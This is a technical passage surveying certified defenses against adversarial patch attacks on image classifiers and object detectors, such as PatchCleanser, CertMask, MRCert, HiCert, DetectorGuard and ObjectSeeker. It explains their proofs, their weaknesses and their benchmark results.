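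Larger patches need larger masks, which lower certified accuracy. With 36 masks and the ViT, certified accuracy was 46.1% against a 64 × 64 pixel patch and 20.5% against a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80% at that size, but fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when the defender prepared for a 192 × 192 patch.

The attacks tested reduced accuracy less than the certificate allows. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues optimized patches against the undefended ViT and ran PatchCleanser on the attacked images. With 100 optimization steps and one random location per image, PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2%. With 200 steps and ten locations, it was 69.9%, while the undefended model got every image wrong. The certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. These patches were not designed to defeat the masking, so a better attack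 might push accuracy closer to that lower bound.

### What the classifier has to tolerate

The proof holds for any classifier, but it certifies an image only if all 666 predictions are correct, and some classifiers rarely meet this condition. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. They used two squares of 128 × 128 pixels. On ImageNet, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the ViT's only from 59.4% to 62.1%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ResNet's certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch rose from 0.9% to 65.3%.

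Traffic signs pose the same problem. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on GTSRB, a German collection of 43 kinds of sign, for a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. Two normally trained networks reached 97.9% and 99.2% accuracy without a defense, but only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images received a certificate. A sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. A mask at the border made the smaller network misclassify about 3% of images, while each of the four masks over the center made it misclassify 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

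Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with extra weight on the central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy under the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Before this training, PatchCleanser had slightly lowered the larger network's accuracy under an actual patch attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%. After it, the network scored 85.7% under attack with PatchCleanser. Each result comes from one training run and 2,000 test images. The comparison also favors the new training method, because the baseline was trained without masks, whereas PatchCleanser normally uses Cutout in training. The results do show that a defender has to retrain for the objects in question and measure the effect.

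Even on ImageNet, certified accuracy varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser with the ViT certified every test image of some classes, including hamsters, but only 4% of the images labeled "screen". Certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, since a mask can hide a small one completely.

### CertMask and the claim that one round is enough

Checking pairs of masks takes a lot of computation, which PatchCURE, a later system, aims partly to reduce. In *CertMask* (AAAI 2026), Lyu, Lin and colleagues claim to eliminate the second round. They report that computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and that certified accuracy is up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. That figure is for the ViT on ImageNet with a 2% patch (75.5% compared with 62.1%), but their results table contains larger gaps, up to 18.5 points for the ResNet with a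 3% patch.

CertMask relies on k-fold coverage, meaning that at least k different masks contain the patch, wherever it lies. A mask of side M contains a patch of side p exactly when the patch's center falls in the mask's central square, of side M − p. If the defender lays these central squares edge to edge, every possible patch lies inside at least one mask. To get six-fold coverage, Lyu and colleagues move the masks closer together, with a horizontal stride of (M − p)/3 and a vertical stride of (M − p)/2. Each possible patch center then lies in 3 × 2 = 6 central squares. Masks that extend past one edge of the image continue at the opposite edge.

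The system classifies the image once under each mask, then applies a rule that Lyu and colleagues state in their overview figure. If all predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label has exactly k votes, where k is the number of masks that contain the patch, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The idea is that those k masks produce correct votes, while the attacker turns all the others to a wrong label.

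An attacker does not have to change all the other predictions. For a 32 × 32 patch, CertMask uses 48 × 48 masks, so M − p is 16 and the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the image shows a truck and six masks contain the patch. If the patch changes the other 1,170 predictions to "tractor", "truck" has exactly six votes and wins. If it changes only 1,169, "truck" has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the system returns "tractor". This could happen without any planning, because a mask that covers all but a thin edge of the patch may well disable it, and every such mask adds a correct vote. The geometry has the same weakness, since it guarantees at least k masks around the patch while the rule depends on exactly k.

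The rule also fails when the patch changes very few predictions. If it changes just six to "tractor" and leaves 1,170 votes for "truck", the system returns "tractor" because that is the label with exactly six votes.

Counting the votes differently would not solve the problem. If the six masks that cover a particular spot yield "tractor" and the other 1,170 yield "truck", the image may show a tractor with a patch at that spot, and the attacker has changed every vote they could. It may also show a truck with a patch somewhere else, and the attacker has changed only those six votes. Both cases remain possible even if the model classifies the clean image correctly with any one mask applied. A system that has only these votes must return the same label in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. PatchCleanser can tell them apart because it adds second masks. If the patch is somewhere else,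 one of the second masks covers it and the label changes back to "truck".

Lyu and colleagues say they prove that their coverage condition is sufficient for certification, but their four theorems concern only geometry: when a mask contains a patch, how many masks single and k-fold coverage require, and how close one of their layouts comes to the minimum. Neither the theorems nor the proofs in the appendix connect coverage to the label that the voting rule returns. The gap therefore remains, and their claimed gain of 13.4 points in certified recovery is not established.

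A single round of masking can support certified detection of attacks. If every single-mask prediction on the clean image is correct, then at least one prediction on the attacked image is correct too, so the predictions either agree on the right label or disagree and trigger a warning. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a one-mask test for detection and a two-mask test for recovery. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks, it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch under the weaker guarantee of detection, close to CertMask's 75.5%.

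Lyu and colleagues do not spell out the check behind their certified accuracy, but their results are consistent with a one-mask test. With a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest with single coverage, at 78.6%, and fell to 74.0% with six-fold coverage, as expected if more masks mean more predictions that have to be correct. Using the same grid of masks six times again gave 78.6%, with the same clean accuracy of 82.0%, because identical masks produce identical predictions. Certified accuracy was about 66.8% against a patch 130 pixels wide, which needs a mask wider than that, yet it had already fallen to 62% with 120-pixel masks, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

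The claim that CertMask needs less computation is also weaker than it looks. Its computation grows linearly with the number of masks, but it uses 1,176 masks and runs the classifier once for each, on every image. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when the first round is unanimous and never more than 666. Xiang and colleagues had also described a variant whose computation grows linearly, called challenger masking. When two masks lead to different labels, it applies both together and drops the mask whose label does not match the new prediction, or one chosen by a fixed rule if neither matches. Under two-mask correctness, this comparison never drops a mask that contains the patch, because every prediction with that mask in place is correct. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks require at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. The certificate is the same as for the original procedure, but clean accuracy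 is slightly lower.

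## Does a certificate apply to an image that arrives in the field?

Certified accuracy is calculated over a whole set of clean, labeled test images, but a system in the field receives an unlabeled image that may already contain a patch. An operator cannot tell from PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet whether the guarantee applies to a particular prediction.

An image that arrives in the field has no true label, so PatchCensor and MRCert compare the masked predictions with the model's own unmasked prediction instead. A patch that is already in the image is harder to deal with than the missing label.

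### Certifying the image that arrives

Zhou and colleagues, who developed MRCert, credit the basic argument to *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022). Let x̂ be the arriving image and x the image the camera would have taken without a patch. The argument assumes that x̂ is either x itself or x with one patch that the threat model R allows.

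The two images then differ only inside one allowed region, so an attacker who can freely set the pixels in that region could turn x̂ back into x. If the system certifies x̂, no allowed change to x̂ alters the output, including the change back to x. Therefore g(x̂) = g(x), and we can conclude this without seeing x.

Voting defenses can issue such a certificate because they only have to count votes. In the earlier example with 19-pixel columns, "truck" led "tractor" by 105 votes, and a 32-pixel patch could shift the lead by at most 100. If an arriving image gets those votes, removing a 32-pixel patch from it cannot change the winner either, so "truck" also wins on the clean original.

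An attacker may still be able to remove the certificate without changing the label. A clean image needs a lead above 200 to keep a lead above 100 after the worst attack. If every column casts one vote and only two labels receive any, that takes at least 213 of the 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues call an image round-trip certified if every patched version of it keeps both its label and a certificate. A voting system with 19-pixel columns reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 32-pixel patch, but only 12.1% of the images were both correctly labeled and round-trip certified.

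### Why PatchCleanser cannot certify a flipped prediction

When the true label is unknown, PatchCleanser's two-mask test instead checks whether the predictions on the masked images all match the prediction on the unmasked image. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean image passes this test, no version of it with a successful patch can pass.

Suppose every prediction on a clean photograph is "truck", and a patch changes the unmasked prediction to "tractor". The mask that covers the patch restores the prediction "truck". A certificate would require "tractor" under every mask, so the attacked image cannot get one. PatchCleanser still returns "truck", as its proof guarantees, but the operator cannot tell that the guarantee applies.

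PatchCleanser's procedure never uses the unmasked prediction, so a defender could leave it out of the test. This would help only against patches that lose their effect under every mask, because the predictions no longer agree if the patch changes even one masked prediction.

The proof does not cover images whose clean originals failed the test. Suppose the mask that covers the patch also hides the truck's most distinctive part, and the model predicts "tractor" under that mask with or without the patch. The attacked image may then receive a certificate for "tractor". PatchCleanser would have returned "tractor" for the clean image too, by the argument above, so the certificate is valid but the label is wrong.

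### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert no longer requires all predictions to agree once it has found a disagreement. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If the unmasked prediction stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever two masks the system adds. Return that prediction.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks with the same property and return the prediction under that pair.
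4. If there is no such pair, return the unmasked prediction.

A label from step 1 receives a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 receives one if, with some mask already applied, the prediction stays the same when any three more are added. Labels from steps 3 and 4 never receive a certificate.

In the truck example, one mask covers the patch and the others hide only clean parts of the image. If the prediction remains "truck" when that mask is combined with each of the others, the attacked image receives a certificate. A "tractor" prediction under some other mask cannot also pass step 2, because adding the mask that covers the patch changes the prediction to "truck".

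The fourth mask is needed because the certificate must hold for every allowed change to the arriving image. That image already contains a patch, so some of the changed versions contain two patches. One mask covers the original patch, another covers the new one, and the other two are used for the test in step 3.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. The attack targeted the underlying network and ignored the defense. The undefended network misclassified 85.4% of the attacked images. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of these, while PatchCURE, a masking defense of the PatchCleanser type, certified none. However, PatchCURE returned the correct label for 67.6% of all 500 images, compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With a 32-pixel patch, every attack on the undefended network succeeded, and MRCert's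 share of correct labels with a certificate fell to 24.8%.

These shares come from a single attack and are not lower bounds. The guaranteed figures come from clean images on which the prediction is correct and stays the same under every combination of four masks.

| System (ImageNet) | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct and round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 19-pixel columns | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
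| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting, 19-pixel columns | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Against a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is about 14 points lower than PatchCURE's. This makes MRCert a poor choice for a system that acts on every label automatically, since a correct label is just as useful to that system without a certificate. MRCert is more useful where certified and uncertified labels lead to different actions, for example if a person reviews only the uncertified ones.

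### Warning instead of recovering

Other defenses keep the classifier's ordinary prediction and warn when masking changes it. Minority Reports masks the image itself and runs the whole network once per mask. According to Xiang and Mittal, this takes about 100 times as much computation as their PatchGuard++ on small CIFAR-10 images and is infeasible on ImageNet. PatchGuard++ runs the most computationally intensive part of the network once and then masks the resulting grid of local features.

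PatchGuard++ warns only if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has confidence above a threshold τ. It therefore certifies a clean image only if every masked prediction is correct with confidence above τ. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 28.0% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.9%.

CrossCert, by Zhou and colleagues, compares two recovery defenses of different types, returns the label from one of them, and warns when they disagree. If both certify a clean image for the same label, no allowed patch can change either output, so CrossCert guarantees the same label without a warning. If no allowed patch can push both to the same wrong label, any wrong label makes them disagree, so CrossCert guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the label.

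All of these guarantees start from a clean image that passed a test, and the operator does not have that image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a German 50 km/h sign. The model classifies the clean sign correctly, but under some masks it predicts "100 km/h". An attacker can place the patch where one of those masks covers it, so that the masked prediction is "100 km/h" whatever the patch contains. If the patch makes every other prediction "100 km/h" too, all the predictions agree and the defense gives no warning.

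In experiments with a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, an actual attack evaded the simple agreement test for almost every image that the test could not certify.

### HiCert's false alerts and false silence

The same paper introduces HiCert, which issues a warning if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has confidence below τ. A clean image receives a certificate if every masked prediction that differs from the true label has confidence below τ.

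This works because one of the masks covers the patch and removes every pixel the attacker controls. The prediction and its confidence under that mask are therefore the same as for the clean image with the same mask. Suppose the attacked image gets a wrong label. If the masked prediction is the true label, it disagrees with the wrong one and triggers a warning. If it is not the true label, its confidence is below τ, which also triggers a warning.

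HiCert's guarantee applies to any predicted label that differs from the true one, so it also covers images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. PatchCensor guarantees a warning only if the patch changes the model's original label. An attacker could therefore take an image that the model already misclassifies and add a patch that suppresses PatchCensor's warning without changing the label.

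Zhou and colleagues compared the warning rules on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, using the same classifier for all of them. Its clean accuracy is 82.5%. The false-alert rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger a warning. The false-silence rate is the share of misclassified clean images that don't trigger one, so it doesn't measure missed attacks.

| Warning rule | Certified accuracy | False alerts | False silence |
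|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

Out of 1,000 clean images, the classifier labels 825 correctly. Simple agreement passes 693 of these without a warning, along with 66 misclassified images. HiCert with τ = 0.8 passes 424 correctly labeled images and 11 misclassified ones. Labels without a warning are therefore correct 97.5% of the time with HiCert, compared with 91.3% with simple agreement. However, HiCert also gives a warning on nearly half of the images that the classifier labeled correctly.

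HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is almost equal to the classifier's clean accuracy, but it can't be interpreted without the false-alert rate, because with τ = 1 HiCert would certify every image and also warn about every image. Against an actual attack, for 94% of the ImageNet images tested, HiCert with τ = 0.8 warned about every successful patch, compared with 67.2% for simple agreement.

Yatsura and colleagues found a similar drawback in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. Their defense certified about 63% of pixels for detection of a patch covering 1% of the image, but it raised false alerts on about 20% of the pixels that the model labeled correctly.

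### What an operator may infer

If a voting defense or MRCert certifies an arriving image, the operator can conclude that the system would have returned the same label without the patch. This holds only if the image contains at most one patch and R allows it. A certified image may still contain a patch, and its label may be wrong because the model would also have misclassified the clean scene. A missing certificate is not evidence of an attack, since many clean images are not certified either.

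A warning means that covering part of the image changed the prediction or, with HiCert, that some prediction had low confidence. This often happens without any patch. In one of HiCert's test images, hiding the dial of a combination lock made the model predict "padlock" with 95% confidence. If attacks are rare, almost all warnings will come from clean images, and operators may learn to ignore them. A warning also doesn't identify the correct label.

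When there is no warning, the label is guaranteed only if the clean original would have met the certification condition, which the operator cannot check. An attacker who can choose among many vehicles and viewpoints will look for scenes that fail the condition. HiCert's labels without a warning were 97.5% accurate on clean test images, but their accuracy may be much lower on images an attacker has selected.

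These results concern classifiers and, in the work of Yatsura and colleagues, models that label pixels. Both always return a label that a defense can certify or flag as doubtful. An object detector that misses a truck returns no box for it, so there is no output to certify. DetectorGuard, a defense for object detectors, handles such missing boxes by issuing alerts.

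## How are object detectors guaranteed not to miss an object?

A certificate for an object guarantees that the detector will still draw a box on that object under any allowed attack. A weaker version guarantees only that the detector will either draw the box or raise an alert. DetectorGuard (2021) gives the weaker guarantee and ObjectSeeker (2022) the stronger one. Both cover only hiding attacks.

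Detection is harder to certify than classification, partly because a scene can contain many objects of very different sizes. When a voting defense classifies a picture, the evidence for the label is usually spread over a large area, so a small patch can corrupt only some of it. In detection, however, the patch may cover all the evidence for a distant car. Xiang and colleagues report in *ObjectSeeker* that 47.2% of objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, cover less than 1% of the image.

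A patch can make a detector miss an object without touching it, because detectors also use an object's surroundings to recognize it. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which a physical patch far from the objects made a detector miss them.

Raising the confidence threshold to get fewer false boxes also makes it easier for an attacker to hide an object. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that attack success against YOLO26s, a current detector, rose from 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 67.9% at 0.7.

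Certified classifiers make many mistakes even on clean images, and running one on every part of an image to draw a box wherever it finds an object would give it far more chances to make them. DetectorGuard classifies 41 × 41 = 1,681 overlapping windows in each 416 × 416 pixel image, so an error rate of only 1% would mean about 17 wrong windows per image.

### DetectorGuard: every sign of an object needs a box

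DetectorGuard avoids this problem by leaving the boxes to an ordinary detector such as YOLOv4. The certified classifier only checks whether the detector has overlooked something. The system works as follows:

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. BagNet-33, a network with receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels, turns the image into a 48 × 48 grid of local features. A classifier scores every 8 × 8 window of this grid for each object class and for "background", after setting negative local scores to zero.
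3. Each grid cell adds up the scores of all windows that contain it and keeps the highest total for any object class. If that total exceeds a threshold, the system marks the cell. The marked cells form an objectness map, which shows where objects are but not what they are.
4. Each box from step 1 erases the marks inside it.
5. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups among the remaining marks. If it finds one, the system raises an alert and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the boxes from step 1 unchanged.

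If a patch makes YOLOv4 miss a truck, no box erases the classifier's marks on the truck, so DetectorGuard raises an alert. If the classifier misses the truck but YOLOv4 finds it, DetectorGuard returns YOLOv4's box. DetectorGuard can therefore use a classifier that misses many objects, as long as it rarely marks empty background as an object. On VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, adding DetectorGuard lowered YOLOv4's average precision only from 92.9% to 92.4%.

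The proof resembles the one for voting defenses. For a given patch position, the verifier knows which local features the patch can reach. Because the classifier sets negative scores to zero, an attacker lowers the objectness most by reducing every score there to zero. The verifier computes the objectness map for this worst case and checks only the part inside the object's true box. If a dense group of marks remains, every attack at that position leaves at least those marks, so either the detector predicts a box that overlaps them or the system raises an alert. An object is certified if this holds for every allowed patch position and the system also detects the object correctly on the clean image.

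However, a box of any class can erase the marks. An attacker could make the detector draw a large "bird" box over a truck. The box would suppress the alert and still count as a detection of the truck under this guarantee. Xiang and Mittal argue that a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. This argument is much weaker for a surveillance system, whose operator needs to know whether the object is a truck or a bird.

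### False alerts and certified recall

Xiang and Mittal measured DetectorGuard's false alerts on clean VOC images, using a confidence threshold at which the detector finds 80% of the objects. With YOLOv4 as the detector, DetectorGuard raised an alert on 4.0% of the images. The rate was 1.7% on KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car, and 1.6% on COCO, where they used a threshold at which the detector finds 60% of the objects.

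They also simulated a detector that finds every object in clean images, which lowered the false-alert rate on VOC from 4.0% to 0.9%. Most of the false alerts with YOLOv4 were therefore probably caused by objects it had missed without any attack. These alerts wrongly report an attack, but they may still be useful to an operator.

Certified recall with YOLOv4 on 500 VOC images against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 0.6% of the image, was 24.6% when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it lay on the object. The simulated perfect detector raised these figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so a better detector hardly helps because the classifier is the limiting factor. By the formula from PatchGuard, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 grid cells in each direction, which is as large as a whole classification window. Large objects keep enough marks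 outside this area. Dogs, which tend to fill much of the picture, reached about 60% certified recall against close patches.

The defender can certify more objects by lowering the threshold for marking a cell, but this causes more false alerts. With the perfect detector, replacing the clipped scores with PatchGuard's robust masking lowered certified recall for patches on the object from 8.3% to 4.7%.

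### ObjectSeeker: one half of the image without the patch

ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, uses an ordinary detector and does not need a certified classifier. It places 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. Each vertical line splits the image into a left and a right part, and each horizontal line splits it into an upper and a lower part. The system blanks out each part in turn and runs the detector on what remains. The detector runs 121 times in total, on 120 masked images and the original.

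Any line that does not cross the patch has the whole patch on one side. Blanking that side removes the patch, whatever its shape. A single patch could avoid removal only if it crossed all 60 lines, which would mean stretching across almost the entire image in both directions. This is why ObjectSeeker can run without any information about the patch.

For example, a truck might occupy columns 100–299 and rows 250–349 of a 620 × 620 pixel image with lines 20 pixels apart, so that its true box measures 200 × 100 pixels. An attacker puts a 62 × 62 pixel patch, exactly 1% of the image, in the middle of the truck, on columns 169–230. The nearest vertical lines that miss the patch are at columns 160 and 240. Blanking everything on the patch's side of either line leaves 60 columns visible at one end of the truck. Horizontal lines can preserve only a strip of the truck 10 pixels high, above or below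 the patch. To certify the truck for this patch position, the detector will probably have to recognize it from 30% of its length.

A patch is easier to remove when it lies away from the object. Xiang and colleagues define a far-patch as one separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's width and height. The lines are about 3% of the image apart, so at least one runs between the patch and the object and leaves the whole object visible. With a close-patch, the nearest usable line may cut off part of the object.

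### Removing duplicates without removing the object

The 120 masked images produce many boxes for the same object, some of which show only part of it. If the system returned all of them, precision would be very low. It therefore prunes them:

1. The detector's boxes on the unmasked image are the base boxes, and those on the masked images are the masked boxes.
2. If a base box with the same label covers more than a share τ of a masked box, the system deletes the masked box. The default value of τ is 0.6.
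3. The system groups the remaining masked boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with the union of its boxes.
4. The output consists of the base boxes and these merged boxes.

In an example from *ObjectSeeker*, the detector produced one base box and eight masked boxes on a clean photograph of a motorbike, and the system deleted all eight masked boxes as duplicates. When a patch made the base box disappear, three masked boxes remained, and the system merged them into one.

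Pruning gives the attacker a new opportunity, because the base boxes come from an image that still contains the patch. The certificate has to rule out the possibility that an attacker creates a base box that barely overlaps the object but still causes the system to delete the correct masked box.

It uses intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that a predicted box covers. If the labels differ, IoA is zero. Let b_gt be the true box and b_m a masked box from a run in which the mask covers the whole patch. Vertical bars stand for area in pixels, and b_m∖b_gt is the part of the masked box that lies outside the true one. The output is certain to contain a box with an IoA above T if

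(|b_m|τ − |b_m∖b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T.

In the truck example, suppose the detector sees only the right end of the truck and draws a "truck" box 70 pixels wide and 100 high. This box has 7,000 pixels, of which 1,000 lie beyond the truck's true box. The true box has 20,000 pixels, so the left side of the condition is

(7,000 × 0.6 − 1,000) / 20,000 = 3,200 / 20,000 = 0.16.

The patch cannot affect this masked box, because the masked image is the same with or without the patch. If no base box covers more than 60% of the masked box, the masked box is kept, and merging it with others can only enlarge it. If a base box causes the masked box to be deleted, that base box covers more than 4,200 of the masked box's 7,000 pixels. At most 1,000 of these lie outside the truck, so more than 3,200 lie on it. The output therefore always contains a "truck" box that covers more than 16% of the truck. This satisfies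 T = 0 and T = 0.1, but not T = 0.2.

A badly fitting masked box can fail the test even if it covers every visible part of the object. If the detector had drawn a box 160 pixels wide, with 10,000 of its 16,000 pixels outside the truck, the left side would be (9,600 − 10,000)/20,000, which is negative. An attacker could then use a base box entirely beside the truck to delete the masked one. With T = 0, the condition requires less than 60% of the masked box to lie outside the true box.

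The verifier repeats the test for every patch position in R. A 62-pixel square that may lie anywhere in this image has 559 × 559 = 312,481 positions. For each position, one half-image that removes the patch and produces a suitable box is enough, but if any position has none, the verifier does not certify the object. Like PatchCleanser's check, this one needs a labeled clean image.

### How many objects receive a certificate

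Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard with the same detector, YOLOR, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds so that the systems found 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in COCO images. DetectorGuard does not guarantee the label, so the fairest comparison is with a version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores labels when it prunes boxes. All certified recalls in the table use T = 0.

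| Dataset | System | Average precision | False alerts | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR, no defense | 94.3% | – | – | – | – |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | none | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | 93.2% | none | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 5.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
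| COCO | YOLOR, no defense | 70.3% | – | – | – | – |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | none | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | 69.8% | none | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 2.4% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | YOLOR, no defense | 93.2% | – | – | – | – |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | none | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | 93.0% | none | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
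| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 0.2% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker lowers average precision by at most 1.4 points and certifies far more objects than DetectorGuard. When labels are ignored, it certifies nearly twice as many objects against over-patches on VOC and six times as many on COCO, mainly because it runs a full detector on large parts of the image, while DetectorGuard relies on a classifier with small receptive fields. Guaranteeing the label as well lowers the share of objects ObjectSeeker certifies by about three points on VOC and COCO, because detectors sometimes confuse similar classes, such as a motorbike and a bicycle, when they see only part of an object.

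If the attacker can place the patch anywhere, only the last column matters, because Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all possible positions was identical to certified recall against over-patches. An opponent who wants to hide their own vehicle can usually attach the patch to it, so the relevant figure for VOC is 18.0%, not 58.9%. The other objects may still be hard to hide, but there is no proof that the system will detect them.

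This figure is low partly because of small objects. A patch that covers 1% of the image is larger than 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects, and may hide them completely. The threat model excludes patches that cover the whole object, but the over-patch test still counts these objects in the total. Larger objects are certified more often, especially against over-patches.

The gap in the far-patch figures needs a different explanation, because at least one half-image shows the whole object without the patch. ObjectSeeker accepts masked boxes only above a minimum confidence, which for YOLOR on VOC is at least 0.8, whatever the threshold for base boxes. This excludes false boxes, but it also rejects many correct masked boxes that could have supported a certificate. Lowering the minimum increases certified recall and reduces precision.

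With Swin, a detector based on a vision transformer, over-patch certified recall rose to 22.5% on VOC but fell to 11.7% on COCO. The patch's shape has little effect. For rectangular patches covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, over-patch certified recall on VOC stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%. ObjectSeeker used the same settings for all of these shapes, whereas PatchGuard and PatchCleanser have to be set up for each shape in advance.

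### What counts as finding an object

All of these certified recalls use T = 0, so any overlap with the true box counts, even if a "truck" box covers only one wheel. This condition is weaker than the usual standard, an IoU above 0.5. On KITTI, the system found only 80% of the objects in clean images by the usual standard, but its far-patch certified recall is 82.3%, so some objects have a certificate even though the detector does not find them by that standard.

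Xiang and colleagues consider T = 0 good enough for counting objects or recognizing traffic signs, but suggest a higher value for a robot that must steer around large obstacles. They also averaged certified recall over different values of T, using YOLOR on VOC. Recall fell from 58.9% at T = 0 to an average of 34.5% for far patches, from 46.7% to 25.7% for close patches, and from 18.0% to 4.35% for over-patches.

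Part of this drop comes from the pruning rule. Even a masked box that matches the true box perfectly gives only |b_gt|τ/|b_gt| = τ on the left side of the condition, so with τ = 0.6 no object can be certified for T of 0.6 or more. If far-patch certified recall stayed at 58.9% up to this limit and then dropped to zero, it would average 35.3%, which is almost the same as the measured average of 34.5%. So when the patch is far away, the certificate usually guarantees that a box covers more than half of the object.

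For over-patches, the loss begins at much lower values of T. If a patch is in the middle of an object, any half-image that removes the patch shows less than half of the object. Unless the detector extends its box into the blanked area, the left side of the condition stays below 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Certified recall can only fall as T rises, so an average of 4.35% means that at most about 9% of VOC objects can be certified for T = 0.5. Raising τ strengthens the guarantee but lowers precision, because the system deletes fewer duplicates.

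A high IoA does not guarantee an accurate position either. A box around the entire image has an IoA of 1 because it covers every object. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the user then knows which classes are present but not where the objects are. An attacker may be able to cause a similar result, because the system merges correct boxes from masked images with boxes from images in which the patch is still partly visible. The certificate guarantees that the box covers a minimum share of the object, but does not limit how far the box extends beyond it.

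This also makes the difference between the two guarantees smaller than it appears. Any system that raises alerts could instead return a box around the whole image for each class, which would satisfy the IoA condition in every case where it previously raised an alert. Xiang and colleagues point out this equivalence. ObjectSeeker's advantage over such a system is practical, since its merged boxes are usually much more useful than boxes around the whole image.

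A second version of ObjectSeeker guarantees a minimum IoU, which also penalizes boxes that are too large. It handles masked boxes near the blanked area separately, because they may show only part of an object. For the others, it deletes duplicates only if their IoU exceeds τ = 0.8. Let A be the area of the true box that the masked box misses, B the area they share, and C the area of the masked box outside the true one. Any box that replaces the masked box then has an IoU with the true box of more than

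(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C).

For a truck of 20,000 pixels and a masked box that misses 2,000 of them but includes no background, this is 0.8 × 18,000 / 20,000 = 0.72. With a required IoU of 0.5, the second version certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects with YOLOR. These figures apply only to far-patches. Xiang and colleagues call the same guarantee significantly harder to achieve against closer patches and report no figures for it, so an object with a patch on it has only the weaker IoA guarantee.

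### Certified detectors since ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker appears to be the newest object detector with a certificate against patches, although a less known successor may exist. *DisPatch* (2025), which presents an empirical defense that regenerates parts of the image, still used ObjectSeeker for comparison and found that ObjectSeeker performed much worse when images contained several patches. HiCert and MRCert, the newer certificates by Zhou and colleagues, are for classifiers.

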